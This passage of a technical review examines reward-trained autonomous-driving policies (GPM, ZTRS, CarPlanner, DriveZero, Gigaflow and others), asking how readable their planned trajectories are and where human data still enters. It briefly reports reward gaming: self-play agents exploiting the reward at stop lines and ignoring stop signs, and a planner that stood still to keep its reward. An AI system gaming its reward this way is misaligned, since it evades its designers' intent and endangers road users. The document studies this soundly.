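**Chunks without recordings.** Nagy, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, trained a chunking policy from reward alone, which makes their method the closest of these to GPM. On the 20 hardest tasks of a robot benchmark called Meta-World, SEAR succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. The best earlier methods reached about 60 per cent, and one of them fell to about 20 per cent when Nagy and colleagues simply made it output chunks. (These averages leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs.)

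The most important feature of SEAR's critic was that it learned a value for every prefix of a chunk. When it learned only from full chunks, the success rate dropped to about 36 per cent. Nagy and colleagues credit this kind of critic to a method published in 2025, but GPM's critic already scored every prefix in 2022. The drop in SEAR's success rate suggests that scoring every prefix does more than make plans of different lengths easier to compare.

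During training, SEAR also has the robot carry out a random number of actions from each chunk before making a new one, so that the policy practices starting from many different states. In tests, SEAR did best when the robot carried out four to six actions from each chunk of ten. Zhang and colleagues had aimed for a similar share, half of each plan.

There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to driving. First, Nagy and colleagues write that current chunking methods do not work on tasks that need very quick reactions, such as walking, and they tested SEAR only on simulated robot arms. Second, SEAR needs about twice as much computation per step. When they compared the methods with updates matched by computing budget, the best earlier method succeeded 62 per cent of the time and SEAR 48 per cent.

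**Learning how long to commit.** GPM decides at every step whether to continue. Several newer methods choose in advance how many actions of a chunk to carry out. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning*, use the critic to score every prefix of a chunk and favour the length with the highest value. In a maze, their agent chose short chunks near corners and long ones on predictable stretches. They explain that a long chunk becomes unsuitable if the world changes unexpectedly, while frequent replanning makes a stochastic policy jitter.

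In *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Gireesh, Ju and Wang (2026) argue that comparing raw values in this way fails. When rewards are rare, the value of a chunk of k actions is roughly γᵏ times the value of the state it leads to. Since γ is less than 1, they conclude that the shortest chunk nearly always has the highest value. They therefore compare each chunk's value with what is normal for its length.

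Their argument seems too strong as a general rule. If a chunk brings the robot closer to a reward, the value of the state it leads to should rise and offset the discount. Shin and colleagues show that, with exact values and a predictable world, a longer prefix has a higher value exactly when its next action is better than replanning. But learned values are never exact, and small errors could easily favour one length over another. GPM largely avoids this problem by comparing plans of the same length.

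In *ExRL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026), robot policies learn to produce chunks by imitation. Reward trains only a small additional network, which sets how much of each chunk the robot carries out. This makes learning fast. In a real-world test, a robot became almost perfect at stacking cubes after about ten minutes of practice. In the basic version, though, the content of the plans comes entirely from demonstrations.

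The method in *Decoupled Q-Chunking* gets the benefits of long action sequences without a policy that outputs them. Its critic scores long chunks of actions, but its policy learns to produce only the beginning of a good chunk, which can be a single action. Li, Park and Levine designed it this way because policies that output long chunks are hard to learn and slow to react. Their method outperformed all the methods they compared it with on six difficult groups of simulated tasks.

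This matters for GPM because its readable plans were a by-product of better learning. If a policy can learn just as well by outputting one action at a time, it may have no plan to show. A developer who wants people to be able to inspect plans would then have to keep them for that purpose, even if they make the policy harder to train.

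## How good is the evidence that GPM's driving plans are readable?

The evidence comes from one experiment in one simulated town. Zhang and colleagues plotted how much reward GPM collected and included pictures of its plans. The pictures are fairly good evidence that the network learned from reward where to point its plans and when to bend them, but much weaker evidence that people can read the plans correctly. The drawn points do not mark where the car will be, part of what makes the plans look sensible was there before training, and the experiment had no human readers.

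### The driving task

The town was Town01, a CARLA map of about 410 by 344 metres with T-junctions and crossroads. Besides the learning car, it contained 20 vehicles on autopilot and 20 pedestrians. Each drive began at a random point on the road, at least ten metres from any other road user. The car had to follow a route to a random goal and stop there.

Twenty times per second, the policy received:

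- a colour image from a front camera, 64 by 64 pixels in size
- the positions of eight waypoints on the route, at 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 metres ahead
- the position of the goal
- the car's velocity, acceleration, rotation and compass direction
- its own previous action

The car earned one point per metre of progress along the route and 100 points for stopping within five metres of the goal. It lost up to 20 points for a collision and up to 20 for running a red light. The collision penalty was also capped at half of the points earned so far in that drive, and the red-light penalty at 30 per cent. A car that hit something after ten metres therefore lost five points, compared with 20 after 100 metres. The reward included nothing for staying in lane or driving smoothly.

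Horizon Robotics' *ALF*, the company's public framework for reinforcement learning, can fill in some details missing from the paper. GPM's three authors are among the first names in its citation. Neither ALF's list of algorithms nor its index of modules includes GPM, though the list of algorithms includes SAC and two other methods that GPM was compared with. ALF also includes a CARLA environment with almost the same reward. Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.suite_carla* (2020) sets the maximum red-light penalty to 10 instead of the paper's 20, so the experiment may have used a different version. The code is still a useful guide to how the experiment probably worked.

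### What the reward curves show

The paper compares GPM with seven other methods: SAC, four that repeat actions in different ways, one that adds a bonus for surprising situations, and one that learns a model of its surroundings. Zhang and colleagues report that in the driving task, GPM learned faster than the others and performed as well or better by the end of training.

The GPM paper also plots the paths that cars drove during training, with 50 drives overlaid in each plot. SAC's drives spread out slowly from the starting point. Drives using Dabney and colleagues' method, which repeats a random action for a random time, reached further, and GPM's reached furthest. GPM's cars made reasonable turns after about 100 drives and managed several turns in a row after about 150.

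This supports the claim that GPM explores well. It is only weak evidence that GPM's plans are readable, because a policy could collect just as much reward with plans that nobody can read.

A high reward does not even guarantee careful driving. A car that completes a 200-metre route but hits another vehicle and runs a red light near the end earns 200 + 100 − 20 − 20 = 260 points, or 87 per cent of what a faultless drive earns. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the rules of a public driving contest, is newer than GPM and penalises the same two mistakes more heavily, with a penalty factor of 1/(1 + 0.7 + 0.4), or about 0.48.

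The time limit may also have penalized caution. The simulator ended a drive after the time the route would take at an average of five metres per second, which is 40 seconds for 200 metres. The default top speed in Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.carla_controller* (2020) is 5.56 metres per second. If the experiment used that default, a 200-metre drive took at least 36 seconds, and a car that waited more than four seconds at a red light missed the 100-point bonus. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the cars crashed, ran red lights or reached their goals.

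### The pictures of plans

One figure gives a top-down view of many plans from each of five stages of training. At first, the plans point in nearly all directions, including backwards. After some training, more of them point forwards. Then shorter plans appear, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as speed adjustments. Longer plans and curved ones follow, and by the end most plans go forwards or turn.

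Another figure shows ten moments from a single drive, again from above. The car follows a roughly straight plan for a while, then switches to a new one as it passes a car in front. It keeps that plan for several steps, then switches to one that curves right and follows it into a right turn. After that, it switches plans twice more.

The second figure is the closest thing in the paper to a test of readability. Someone looking at the curved plan at the junction would probably guess that the car is about to turn right, and it does. But Zhang and colleagues printed only one drive, and a few chosen pictures cannot show how often such guesses would be correct.

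The researchers produced the overhead view only for the figures. It is sharper than the policy's camera image and shows the whole junction, so a viewer can see a good reason for a plan even if the policy had no access to that reason.

### Where the points are, and where the car goes

During training, the target was to keep each of GPM's one-second plans for half a second. At five metres per second, the car travels 2.5 metres in that time, roughly half its length. Anyone watching the plans live would have very little time to use them.

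The car could not complete a normal right turn on one plan. At the default top speed, it would need 1.7 seconds to drive a quarter circle with a radius of six metres, which is 9.4 metres long. The drawn line can still extend around the whole corner, because the network can place each setpoint up to 20 metres ahead or behind and up to 20 metres to either side.

Those setpoints are targets for the controller, not future positions, and the environment shortens each of them before the controller uses it. If *a* is the setpoint and ‖*a*‖ its distance from the car in metres, the controller receives

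ã = a × max(‖a‖ − 3, 0) / ‖a‖

The setpoint's direction stays the same and its distance shrinks by three metres. A distance of eight metres becomes five, and a distance of two metres becomes zero, which makes the car brake.

The rule is sensible because without it, only a setpoint exactly at the car's position would mean "stop", and random exploration would almost never produce one. Under the rule, every setpoint within three metres of the car means "stop", and that circle covers about 1.8 per cent of the area in which the network can place setpoints.

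But the rule also means that a plan made of true future positions would not move the car at all. At five metres per second, the car's next position is 25 centimetres away, well inside the braking circle. It would lie outside the circle only at speeds above 60 metres per second.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the line of setpoints can differ from the car's actual motion. Suppose the controller keeps the car at a steady five metres per second when the setpoint is always eight metres ahead. Each setpoint is fixed on the road, so to stay eight metres ahead of the moving car, each must be 25 centimetres further along than the one before. The first is eight metres from the car's starting position and the last is 12.75 metres from it. After one second, the car has travelled five metres and is still three metres short of the first setpoint.

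Someone who mistook the last point for the car's position after one second would overestimate its speed by a factor of about two and a half. The drawn line could also be misleading at corners, because a car that steers towards a point eight metres ahead starts to turn before it reaches the bend, and so may cut a corner that the line goes around.

Readers can misread short plans in the opposite way. If the 20 setpoints run from one metre to 2.8 metres ahead, they all lie inside the braking circle and the car stops, even though the plan looks like a car creeping forwards.

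A viewer who knew these rules could allow for them. An untrained viewer could probably still read a plan's direction easily, because the shortening rule leaves it unchanged, but would be likely to misread its speed and exact position.

### What the designers built in

The plans in the figures look smooth, and it is tempting to credit the training for that. Much of the smoothness comes from the design. In the driving version, the generator computes each setpoint from the two before it:

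aᵢ₊₁ = aᵢ + (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + g

The term in brackets repeats the last step, and g is a learned correction. If g is close to zero, the points continue in a straight line at equal distances. An untrained network with small corrections therefore produces tidy lines, though in random directions, which fits the first picture in the training series.

Zhang and colleagues also added a training penalty on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The penalty applies to the largest jerk along each planned line. It does not depend on traffic or the route, so it would smooth a plan that leads into a wall just as well as one that leads around a corner.

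The network may not have chosen most of the points individually either. To save computation, it can output a few anchor points and have a program place the rest evenly along straight lines between them, a method called linear interpolation. The paper says that this work used linear interpolation but doesn't give the number of anchor points. If there were five, the network would choose ten of the plan's 40 coordinates and the program would calculate the rest.

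The network outputs points on the ground instead of steering and throttle values, so its plan can be drawn as a line. A hand-written PID controller handles the pedals and steering, which makes the driving easier to control. In the version that Horizon Robotics published, the steering command can change by at most 0.1 per step and cannot exceed 0.8. Going from straight ahead to the maximum therefore takes at least eight steps, or 0.4 seconds, however sharply the plan bends. Some of the smoothness of the driving probably comes from the limit on how fast the steering can change.

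During training, the plans shifted from random directions to going forward and turning. The formula, the action space and the controller were the same at the beginning and end of training, and the jerk penalty does not favour forwards over backwards, so the shift must have come mainly from reward. This is the strongest part of the evidence, and it supports the claim that nobody had to show the network correct paths.

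Some of the increase in curved plans may reflect where the car was rather than what the generator had learned. Early in training, the car seldom gets as far as a junction, so few of its plans should curve. Later it reaches many junctions. Zhang and colleagues could have separated the two effects by giving the network the same scenes at every stage and plotting its plans for those.

### Do the turns come from the camera or the route?

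The policy received the route as a list of positions, along with the image. Close to a right turn, the waypoints at one, three and ten metres already trace the bend, and a policy could copy it without using the image. A right-turning plan therefore doesn't necessarily show that the policy has recognized a junction.

In the code from Horizon Robotics, the progress reward depends on how much closer the car gets to the waypoint about ten metres ahead, and the policy receives that waypoint's position. On an empty road, a policy that simply steered towards the waypoint would collect most of the available progress reward.

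The same code produces a convincing line without any learning or knowledge of what is in the image. For display, a program draws a green line on the camera image through the waypoints 10, 30 and 100 metres ahead. At a junction, this line bends into the correct road.

The pass in the printed drive is better evidence that the policy used its camera. The waypoints contain no information about other vehicles, and the camera is the only sensor that could have detected the car in front before any contact. But this is only one pass, and the policy might have moved sideways at that moment for another reason.

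The image was also very coarse. The paper does not give the camera's field of view, but if it was 90 degrees, a car 1.8 metres wide would be about six pixels wide at ten metres and three at 20 metres. The head of a traffic light, about 30 centimetres across, would cover half a pixel at 20 metres. The policy could hardly have seen a red light from that distance, although a viewer who saw the plan become shorter on the way to the light would naturally connect the two.

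The network's design makes it hard to tell from a plan which input mattered. The network turns each input, including the image and the route, into a list of numbers of the same length and adds the lists together. The generator works from the combined list. Training adjusts this part of the network only through the critic, so it learns to keep whatever helps predict reward, which could be the shape of the road in the image, the waypoints, or both.

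### Three missing measurements

Zhang and colleagues did not ask people to predict the car's movements from GPM's plans. Such a test would need a simpler display for comparison. One option is to use SAC, which in this environment also outputs a setpoint at each step. That setpoint could be drawn as an arrow showing direction and, roughly, speed. If people predict the car's movement equally well from SAC's arrow, GPM's other 19 points add nothing for a reader. The green line through the waypoints would make another good comparison, because it shows the turns but nothing about the policy.

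Zhang and colleagues give no figure for how closely the cars did what their plans showed. Measuring the distance between the setpoints and the driven path would be unfair, since the two are supposed to differ. It would be better to simulate the controller and the car for each plan and compare the predicted path with the real one. One could do this separately for the part of the plan the car carried out and the part it discarded.

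The paper's comparisons between versions of GPM change only how long the plans are and how long the agent keeps them. None removes the built-in help from the straight-line formula or the jerk penalty. A network trained without either might still learn to drive but produce zigzag plans that the controller smooths out. Reward would then explain the driving but not the tidy plans. The plans might also look much the same, because a car that swerves makes slower progress.

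### The claimed advantages

One of the three advantages Zhang and colleagues claim over standard end-to-end driving is that the plans can communicate the algorithm's intent. This is plausible for direction. A viewer can learn more from a plan that bends right than from a steering value alone, and in the printed drive the car follows such a plan into a right turn. The claim is doubtful for speed unless someone first explains the setpoints to the viewer. The pictures do not support the claim if "intent" includes the reason for a manoeuvre, since a plan copied from the waypoints would look the same as one based on the camera.

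They also write that plans make it easier to see how behaviour changes during training. The five-stage figure supports this well. An engineer who saw plans still pointing in all directions late in training would know that something had gone wrong. The plots of driven paths also show progress, and they work for SAC, which has no multi-step plans. But plans also show what a network would try next, even when the car has not moved far.

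The remaining claim is that later parts of a driving system could adjust the plans, because the plans are "spatial-temporal trajectories" with a grounded meaning. The experiment did not test this, and the setpoints make adjustment harder than the claim suggests. Suppose a safety module has to make the car creep forwards at one metre per second for a better view of a junction. If the module treats the points as positions, it will place them five centimetres apart, starting just in front of the car. All of them fall inside the braking circle, so the car stands still.

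The module would also have to check every plan after GPM chooses it, and intervene repeatedly. If it edits the current plan to make the car wait, the critic may give GPM's next, unedited plan a higher value because that plan would make more progress.

These problems look solvable if a program first converts the setpoints into a predicted path. A display for human viewers could also show that path instead of the setpoints.

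## What replaces plan labels in newer reward-trained systems?

GPM learned to drive in a simulator from small rendered images. Since 2025, several groups have used reward to train driving policies on real camera images or at a much larger scale. Most stress that they need little or no human driving data, but they mean different things by this. A policy trained without human paths as the correct answers can still choose among paths that people drove, head for places where people went, or copy another network's driving.

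To find out what replaced the plan labels in a particular system, one can ask:

- where the form of the plan comes from
- what computes the reward, and what that program has to know about the scene
- how the part of the network that processes images learned to do so
- whether recorded human driving enters anywhere else

### Choosing from a list of human paths

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) believe ZTRS is the first system to learn planning purely from rewards on real camera images. Like CoverNet, ZTRS chooses from a vocabulary of trajectories, but it plans the car's own path. The vocabulary contains 16,384 paths, each four seconds long with ten positions per second.

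The paths ZTRS chooses from come from nuPlan, a dataset of about 1,500 hours of human driving in four cities. A clustering program grouped similar paths and kept one typical path from each group. Human drivers therefore determined what a ZTRS plan can look like, although the network was not given the path a driver took in each scene. Even an untrained version would output a smooth path that a car could follow.

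Li, Yao and colleagues find it interesting that the chosen paths resemble human ones although the network never imitated anybody. The resemblance in shape is unsurprising, since the network chooses from a list that contains only human-like paths. Reward determined which path it chose, such as a right turn at the junction instead of a path straight across it.

A rule-based program computes the reward by scoring every path on the list in every training scene. The car must not be at fault in a collision, leave the drivable area, drive against traffic or run a red light. These four conditions act as multipliers, so failing one can reduce the whole score to zero. The rest of the score is a weighted average of ratings for keeping a safe time gap, making progress, staying in lane and driving comfortably.

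To compute all this, the program needs a map and the positions of other road users over the next four seconds. This is privileged information, meaning exact facts about the scene that are available during training but not to the deployed policy. ZTRS receives only the images and the car's own state.

### Training on every path at once

The usual way to train a policy of this kind is to draw one path at random, look at its reward, and make that path more or less probable. With thousands of paths, most draws are uninformative. But ZTRS's program has already scored the entire list, so training can use all the scores together. Li, Yao and colleagues call this exhaustive policy optimization. In each scene *s*, it changes the network in the direction

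g = Σₐ Ψ(s, a) ∇π(a | s)

The sum runs over all paths *a* on the list. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives path *a*, and ∇π(a | s) is the change to the network that would raise this probability fastest. Ψ(s, a), the advantage, measures how much better or worse the path is than the others.

The formula follows from the usual method, which averages Ψ × ∇log π over randomly drawn paths. Since ∇log π equals ∇π / π and the program draws each path with probability π, the two π's cancel and leave the sum above. The direction is the same on average, but it no longer depends on which path the program drew.

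Suppose, with invented numbers, that the list has only three paths for our car behind a slower one. Following the slower car around the corner scores 0.9, cutting across the pavement scores 0, and stopping on the spot scores 0.6. Subtracting the average score of 0.5 gives advantages of +0.4, −0.5 and +0.1. ZTRS also divides these by their spread. If all three paths start out equally probable, one update makes following more probable, stopping slightly more probable, and cutting across the pavement less probable.

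Using every path gave an overall score of 85.3 out of 100 on Navtest, compared with 75.0 for random draws. Navtest is a set of recorded scenes on which a program scores four-second plans by the rules described above.

ZTRS uses reinforcement learning only in a limited sense, because the car doesn't move during training and no critic estimates what will happen after the plan ends. For each scene, training grades 16,384 candidate plans instead of supplying one correct plan, as imitation does. With about 103,000 training scenes, that makes roughly 1.7 billion grades, which a program can compute once and reuse.

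Two other parts of ZTRS rely on ordinary supervised learning. Its image network had already learned to detect objects in three dimensions or, in another version, to estimate depth. Its "scoring heads", which are small output networks, learn to predict each component of the rule-based score. ZTRS picks its final path using a weighted average of the policy's probability and these predictions, so the displayed plan does not come from the reward-trained policy alone.

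The list of paths also affects performance. When Li, Yao and colleagues let the trained network choose from only 8,192 paths, its score fell from 85.3 to 82.0 on Navtest but rose from 43.4 to 45.5 on Navhard, a harder set that includes synthetic scenes.

### When successive plans disagree

A plan is of little use to a viewer if the next one contradicts it. If the plan changes from passing a slower car to staying behind it and back again over three frames, the viewer can easily read each plan but can't tell what the car is about to do.

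Navtest includes a measure of this, called extended comfort. It compares plans from successive moments and fails them if they demand motions that differ too much. Li, Yao and colleagues trained the same kind of network in five ways:

| What the network learned from | Comfort between successive plans | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paths | 80.5 | 88.5 | 86.2 |
| The top-scoring path in each scene, as a label | 18.5 | 88.3 | 76.7 |
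| Rewards for all paths | 53.8 | 89.3 | 84.2 |
| Rewards for all paths, with a consistency term | 77.2 | 84.1 | 85.3 |
| Reward for one random path, with a consistency term | 36.1 | 73.0 | 75.0 |

Training on reward alone produced plans that were good individually but jumped between frames, probably because many paths on the list have nearly the same score, so a small change in the image can change which one is chosen. Using the top-scoring path as a label made the jumping much worse, probably because which path scores highest changes almost arbitrarily from scene to scene.

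Human labels largely avoid this problem. The labels for successive frames come from one continuous drive, and a driver who has decided to wait behind the slower car is usually still waiting half a second later. Imitation learning therefore gets consistency from the recordings automatically, while developers who train with reward have to notice that it is missing.

The consistency term is simple. If E is the rule-based score, the advantage becomes

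Ψ = E − 0.2 × (1 if the path clashes with the previous plan, otherwise 0)

before the program rescales it. The "previous plan" is the path the policy gave the highest probability one frame earlier. This raised comfort between plans by 23.4 points but cost 5.2 points of progress, perhaps because the policy now holds on to cautious plans for longer.

With the term, reward training came within a point of imitation overall, but it had an advantage because its reward formula is almost the same as the test score's. In the closed-loop simulator HUGSIM, ZTRS scored 28.9 out of 100 and a similar imitation-based system scored 28.6. Both results suggest that rewards can replace human answers at roughly equal quality.

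Reward may not be the only cause of the jumping, because choosing the highest-scoring path from a dense list probably makes plans unstable however the network learned its scores. On the first stage of Navhard, that same imitation-based system, which also scores a list of paths, had an extended comfort of 40.4, slightly below ZTRS's 44.0. LTF, an imitation-trained network that outputs a single path, had 79.1.

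ZTRS addresses the problem by changing how the network ranks plans, while GPM does so later, using a threshold for switching plans as the car drives.

### Human paths inside the reward

*CarPlanner* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) generates plans similarly to GPM. Its network outputs the car's future positions one at a time, in order, to form a path. The network receives road users and a map as structured data instead of images, so it isn't end-to-end.

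Such a plan can be inconsistent. If the network draws each position at random, the first few positions may begin a pass while the rest fall back behind the slower car. CarPlanner prevents this by fixing a route and an average speed for the whole plan. With up to five routes and 12 speeds, it can generate up to 60 candidate plans, and a rule-based selector helps pick one. GPM gets a similar effect by making only the first step of its plan random.

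The main difference is CarPlanner's reward, which at every step subtracts the distance between the planned position and the human driver's position at that moment. It also subtracts one point for a collision or for leaving the drivable area. Without the distance term, CarPlanner's score in closed-loop nuPlan tests fell from 94.07 to 31.79, and its plans mostly kept the car still.

The remaining reward gave the car nothing for moving. As Zhang, Liang and colleagues explain, the car starts in a safe place and can only lose reward by leaving it, so standing still was the correct response. GPM earned a point per metre and did not have this problem. The human path made up for the missing progress term, while also telling the network where to go and how fast, so this result doesn't show that networks need human paths to learn planning.

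CarPlanner uses a discount factor of 0.1, so a reward one step later counts for a tenth as much and a reward two steps later for a hundredth. Training therefore pushes each position towards the human's position at almost the same moment and gives little weight to later consequences. This is close to imitation, and the best imitation-trained version of the same planner scored nearly as well, at 93.41. Zhang, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on expert paths may prevent the planner from finding better solutions than human drivers do.

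*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is an end-to-end system that combines reward training with imitation of human driving. Horizon Robotics, the company behind GPM, was involved in the project. RAD trains inside photorealistic reconstructions of recorded streets. Its image network first learns from labelled maps and road users, and its planning part then imitates a large set of human drives. Reward training begins after that and alternates with further imitation.

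Two of RAD's four penalties are for collisions, and the other two are for straying too far from the human driver's position or heading. The penalties are there partly because the reconstructions become noisy once the car has crashed or strayed, which is also why any of the four events ends the run. Gao, Chen and colleagues kept the imitation steps because exploration can make the driving less smooth and less like a human's. They report a collision rate about a third that of imitation-based methods.

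RAD's output covers only half a second, at constant speed and a constant rate of turn. At eight metres per second, that is a four-metre arc. A viewer who saw the arc drawn on the road would learn little more than from the steering angle and the speedometer.

### Do self-play agents output a plan?

Gigaflow, described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), trains a driving policy without human driving data. It uses self-play, in which copies of the policy control up to 150 simulated road users on a map at once. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres and takes under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

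The simulator places the agents' goals at random points on the map. It rewards them for reaching those goals, avoiding collisions and staying centred in their lane, and penalizes them for running red lights, ignoring stop signs, and accelerating or jerking too hard. The weights of these terms vary by agent, so some drive cautiously and a few drive against traffic. Since each agent receives only its own weights, it has to learn to cope with unpredictable neighbours.

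In simulation, the policy drives about three million kilometres between incidents. But it receives the positions of lanes, stop lines and nearby vehicles as numbers, so it is not an end-to-end system.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe the policy's behaviour as "long-horizon planning without any dedicated planning or search modules". For example, agents make multi-point turns to get around an accident, which takes a long series of suitable actions. However, the network outputs only one action at each step. It does not produce a sequence of future positions that someone could inspect beforehand, so Gigaflow does not output a plan in the sense used here.

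The same is true of OpenGigaflow, an open-source version of Gigaflow that Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues released in December 2026 (*Announcing OpenGigaflow*). Its network has 3.8 million parameters and no memory, so it cannot store a plan from one step to the next. It scored 91.8 on a nuPlan benchmark with reactive traffic and 90 on a set of long CARLA routes, compared with 93.8 and 92 for Gigaflow. In one self-play setting, its agents drove about 680,000 kilometres between infractions.

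The online replays of OpenGigaflow show the next goals of the car the viewer is following as a row of markers ahead of it. The simulator chose these points and gave them to the agent, so they show where the car is supposed to go, as a line through GPM's route waypoints would. The markers can easily be mistaken for the car's plan.

Systems of this kind provide the clearest evidence that good driving does not require a visible plan. They also depend heavily on the reward, because they have no recorded driving to learn from where the reward is incomplete. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained in a similar way on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu. They negotiated intersections without collisions in constructed scenarios, but they also exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, disregarded stop signs and relied too much on other vehicles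 to cooperate. They may have relied on cooperation because they had trained only with copies of themselves.

### Turning a reward-trained driver into a source of labels

To get a path from an agent that outputs single actions, researchers can let it drive for four seconds in a simulator and record where it goes. Several systems from 2026 use this procedure, called a rollout, to train a second network that works from camera images.

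*DriveZero* (Hao He, Chengcheng Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from the carmaker Xiaomi. It begins with a teacher policy that receives privileged information about road users, lanes and traffic lights. At each step, the teacher outputs how quickly to change the acceleration and the steering angle. The teacher starts with random parameters and learns from rewards in simulated worlds built from about 920,000 recorded nuPlan scenes. Training runs nearly 200,000 of these worlds in parallel and takes about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors.

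The teacher's reward at each step is

r = h + (1 − d) × (g + (q₁ × q₂ × … × q₆) / 110)

Here h is a penalty for a collision or for leaving the road, and d is 1 if such an event has ended the run and 0 otherwise. The bonus g is 0.5 points the first time the car gets within 1.5 metres of a goal. The six q's are scores between 0 and 1 for driving quality, such as comfort, lane position and time to collision. The number of steps in a run is 110. Because the scores are multiplied, one bad score lowers the result more than it would in an average. If five are perfect and one is 0.2, the product is 0.2, while the average would be 0.87.

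For each recorded scene, the trained teacher then drives for 20 steps, or four seconds, while the other road users move as they did in the recording. The resulting path becomes the target for the camera-only planner, called the student. The student outputs 64 candidate paths, and training moves only the candidate closest to the teacher's path:

loss = minₘ distance(candidate m, teacher's path)

This lets different candidates specialize in different manoeuvres. A separate part of the student learns to predict rule-based scores for the candidates, and the car follows the candidate with the highest predicted score.

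The Xiaomi team correctly says that the student learns without human trajectories. But it does learn from plan labels, because a program supplies a path as the right answer for each scene. The student learns to plan by imitation, although the teacher learned to drive from reward.

**Are the machine's labels better?** On Navtest, a small version of the student scored 93.92 when it learned from human paths and 93.61 when it learned from the teacher's. The teacher's advantage is that one can ask it for more. Given the same scene and a different destination, it produces another path, whereas the recording shows only where the driver went. With these extra destinations, the score rose to 94.41. The largest version, trained with additional simulated scenes, reached 95.3, compared with 94.8 for the recorded human drivers. (These scores use an older formula than the ZTRS scores, so the two sets are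 not comparable.)

The teacher still depends on recordings of human driving for its starting scenes and its training goals, which are places the driver reached later in the same recording. For example, if the driver turned right, the teacher's goal lies around the corner to the right. The teacher learns by itself how to get there, but the choice to turn right comes from the human driver.

Gaps in the reward can also affect the labels. The final teacher's reward has no term for running red lights. In a smaller experiment, adding such a term reduced red-light violations from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent, but it also lowered all six benchmark scores, which do not count red lights. Despite this omission from the final teacher's reward, the student scored 99.8 and 98.6 for traffic-light compliance in the two stages of Navhard.

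The teacher drove smoothly, but its successive plans were inconsistent. It scored between 96 and 99 for comfort when driving in nuPlan. On Navhard, its extended comfort score, which compares successive four-second rollouts, was only 18.2 in the first stage and 10.9 in the second. The student scored higher, at 51.6 and 41.3, perhaps because training on many similar scenes evens out some of the differences between their labels.

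**Self-play teachers.** In *TerraTransfer++*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in removing human driving from the teacher. Their self-play agent starts from computer-generated positions on real maps and drives toward computer-generated goals 20 to 100 metres away. The agent "publishes no planned trajectory", so they recorded 600 million stretches of its driving, each up to eight seconds long, and trained a second teacher to produce such paths. A camera-based student then learned from the second teacher.

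A human-driven path still plays a small role here, too. In the recorded scenes used to train the camera network, the goal is the end point of the path the human drove.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) takes a similar approach with a system called Gigapixel, but its student drives during training. Whenever the student enters a new situation, the teacher drives for four seconds in a copy of the simulator to create a target path. The student therefore also gets labels for situations caused by its own mistakes, which recordings of good driving rarely contain.

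Plans learned from rollouts have a clear advantage over GPM's for a human reader, who can tell speed from the spacing of the points without knowing anything about the controller. This is possible because the points are positions that a simulated car actually reached, including any corrections it made on the way, whereas GPM's points are setpoints.

The link between plan and action can be looser. The second teacher in *TerraTransfer++* has one output for the next action and another for the eight-second path, and nothing guarantees that they agree. Xiong and colleagues therefore replace the first point of each path, a tenth of a second ahead, with the position the chosen action leads to. The other 79 points remain a learned forecast of what the agent usually does. The forecast also depends on random numbers, so the same scene can yield different plans.

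A high score for plans does not show that they are good forecasts. *TerraTransfer++* also includes a camera-based student that outputs single actions rather than plans. Because HUGSIM's standard scoring requires a plan, Xiong and colleagues submitted the next action followed by a comfortable stop. Every submitted plan therefore showed the car braking to a stop, even when it went on driving. The student still scored 0.528 out of 1, compared with 0.344 for the best of the other systems, all of which submitted real plans. Scoring the student's actual driving instead gave a similar result of 0.548.

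### What each system still needs

All of these systems need exact knowledge of the scene. A simulator supplies it to GPM's reward program and to Gigaflow. For real images, it has to come from boxes and maps that match the recordings. Xiong and colleagues point out that software can produce these labels automatically, and that one set can serve many planners because the labels don't specify how to drive. The distinction is fair, but a system trained without demonstrations can still depend on labels.

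The image networks need varying amounts of labelling. DriveZero's learned to match the internal features of four existing vision networks on unlabelled images, though those four may have been trained on labels. *TerraTransfer++* adds small layers to an existing network and trains them on about 1.8 million real images paired with scene data. GPM's image network is unusual in learning from the driving reward itself.

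The Xiaomi team has tried the teacher in real traffic on a small fleet of cars with more conventional perception. Separate modules detect objects, map the road and supply the goals, so in these tests the reward-trained teacher was the planning part of a decomposed pipeline.

| System | What gives the plan its form | What computes the reward | How image processing learned | Where human driving enters |
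|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | A straight-line formula, a smoothness penalty and corrections learned from reward | A program in the simulator | From the driving reward, through the critic | Nowhere, as far as reported |
| ZTRS | A list of 16,384 paths | Driving rules applied to a map and road users' positions | Earlier training on object detection or depth, then training on the scores | The paths on the list |
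| CarPlanner | Positions generated one by one for a fixed route and speed | Distance from the human path, plus penalties for crashing or leaving the road | No images | The reward, and the route and speed used in training |
| RAD | A half-second arc | Penalties for crashing or straying from the human path | Labelled maps and road users, plus imitation and reward | Imitation before and during reward training, and the reward |
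| Gigaflow and OpenGigaflow | No plan | A program in the simulator | No images | Nowhere |
| DriveZero | Four-second rollouts of a reward-trained teacher | A program in worlds built from recordings (teacher only) | Matching the features of existing vision networks | The teacher's starting scenes and training goals |
| TerraTransfer++ | Recorded driving of a self-play agent | A program in the simulator (teacher only) | An existing network with added layers, trained on images paired with scene data | The goal given to the camera network in training |

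## Can a plan be read from a policy's internal state?

Gigaflow does not output a plan that could be drawn, but its network's activations, the numbers its layers compute between input and output, might still contain something like a plan. Researchers can make activations visible in several ways, which need different labels. Displaying what the activations contain is not enough to show that the policy uses it.

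### A picture trained alongside the policy

Chen, Li and Tomizuka (2020), in *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car in the CARLA simulator with the reinforcement learning algorithm SAC. The car receives a small camera image and a top-down lidar image, on which a program draws the route as a blue line. A network compresses the recent inputs into a latent state of 288 numbers, and the policy uses them to choose control commands.

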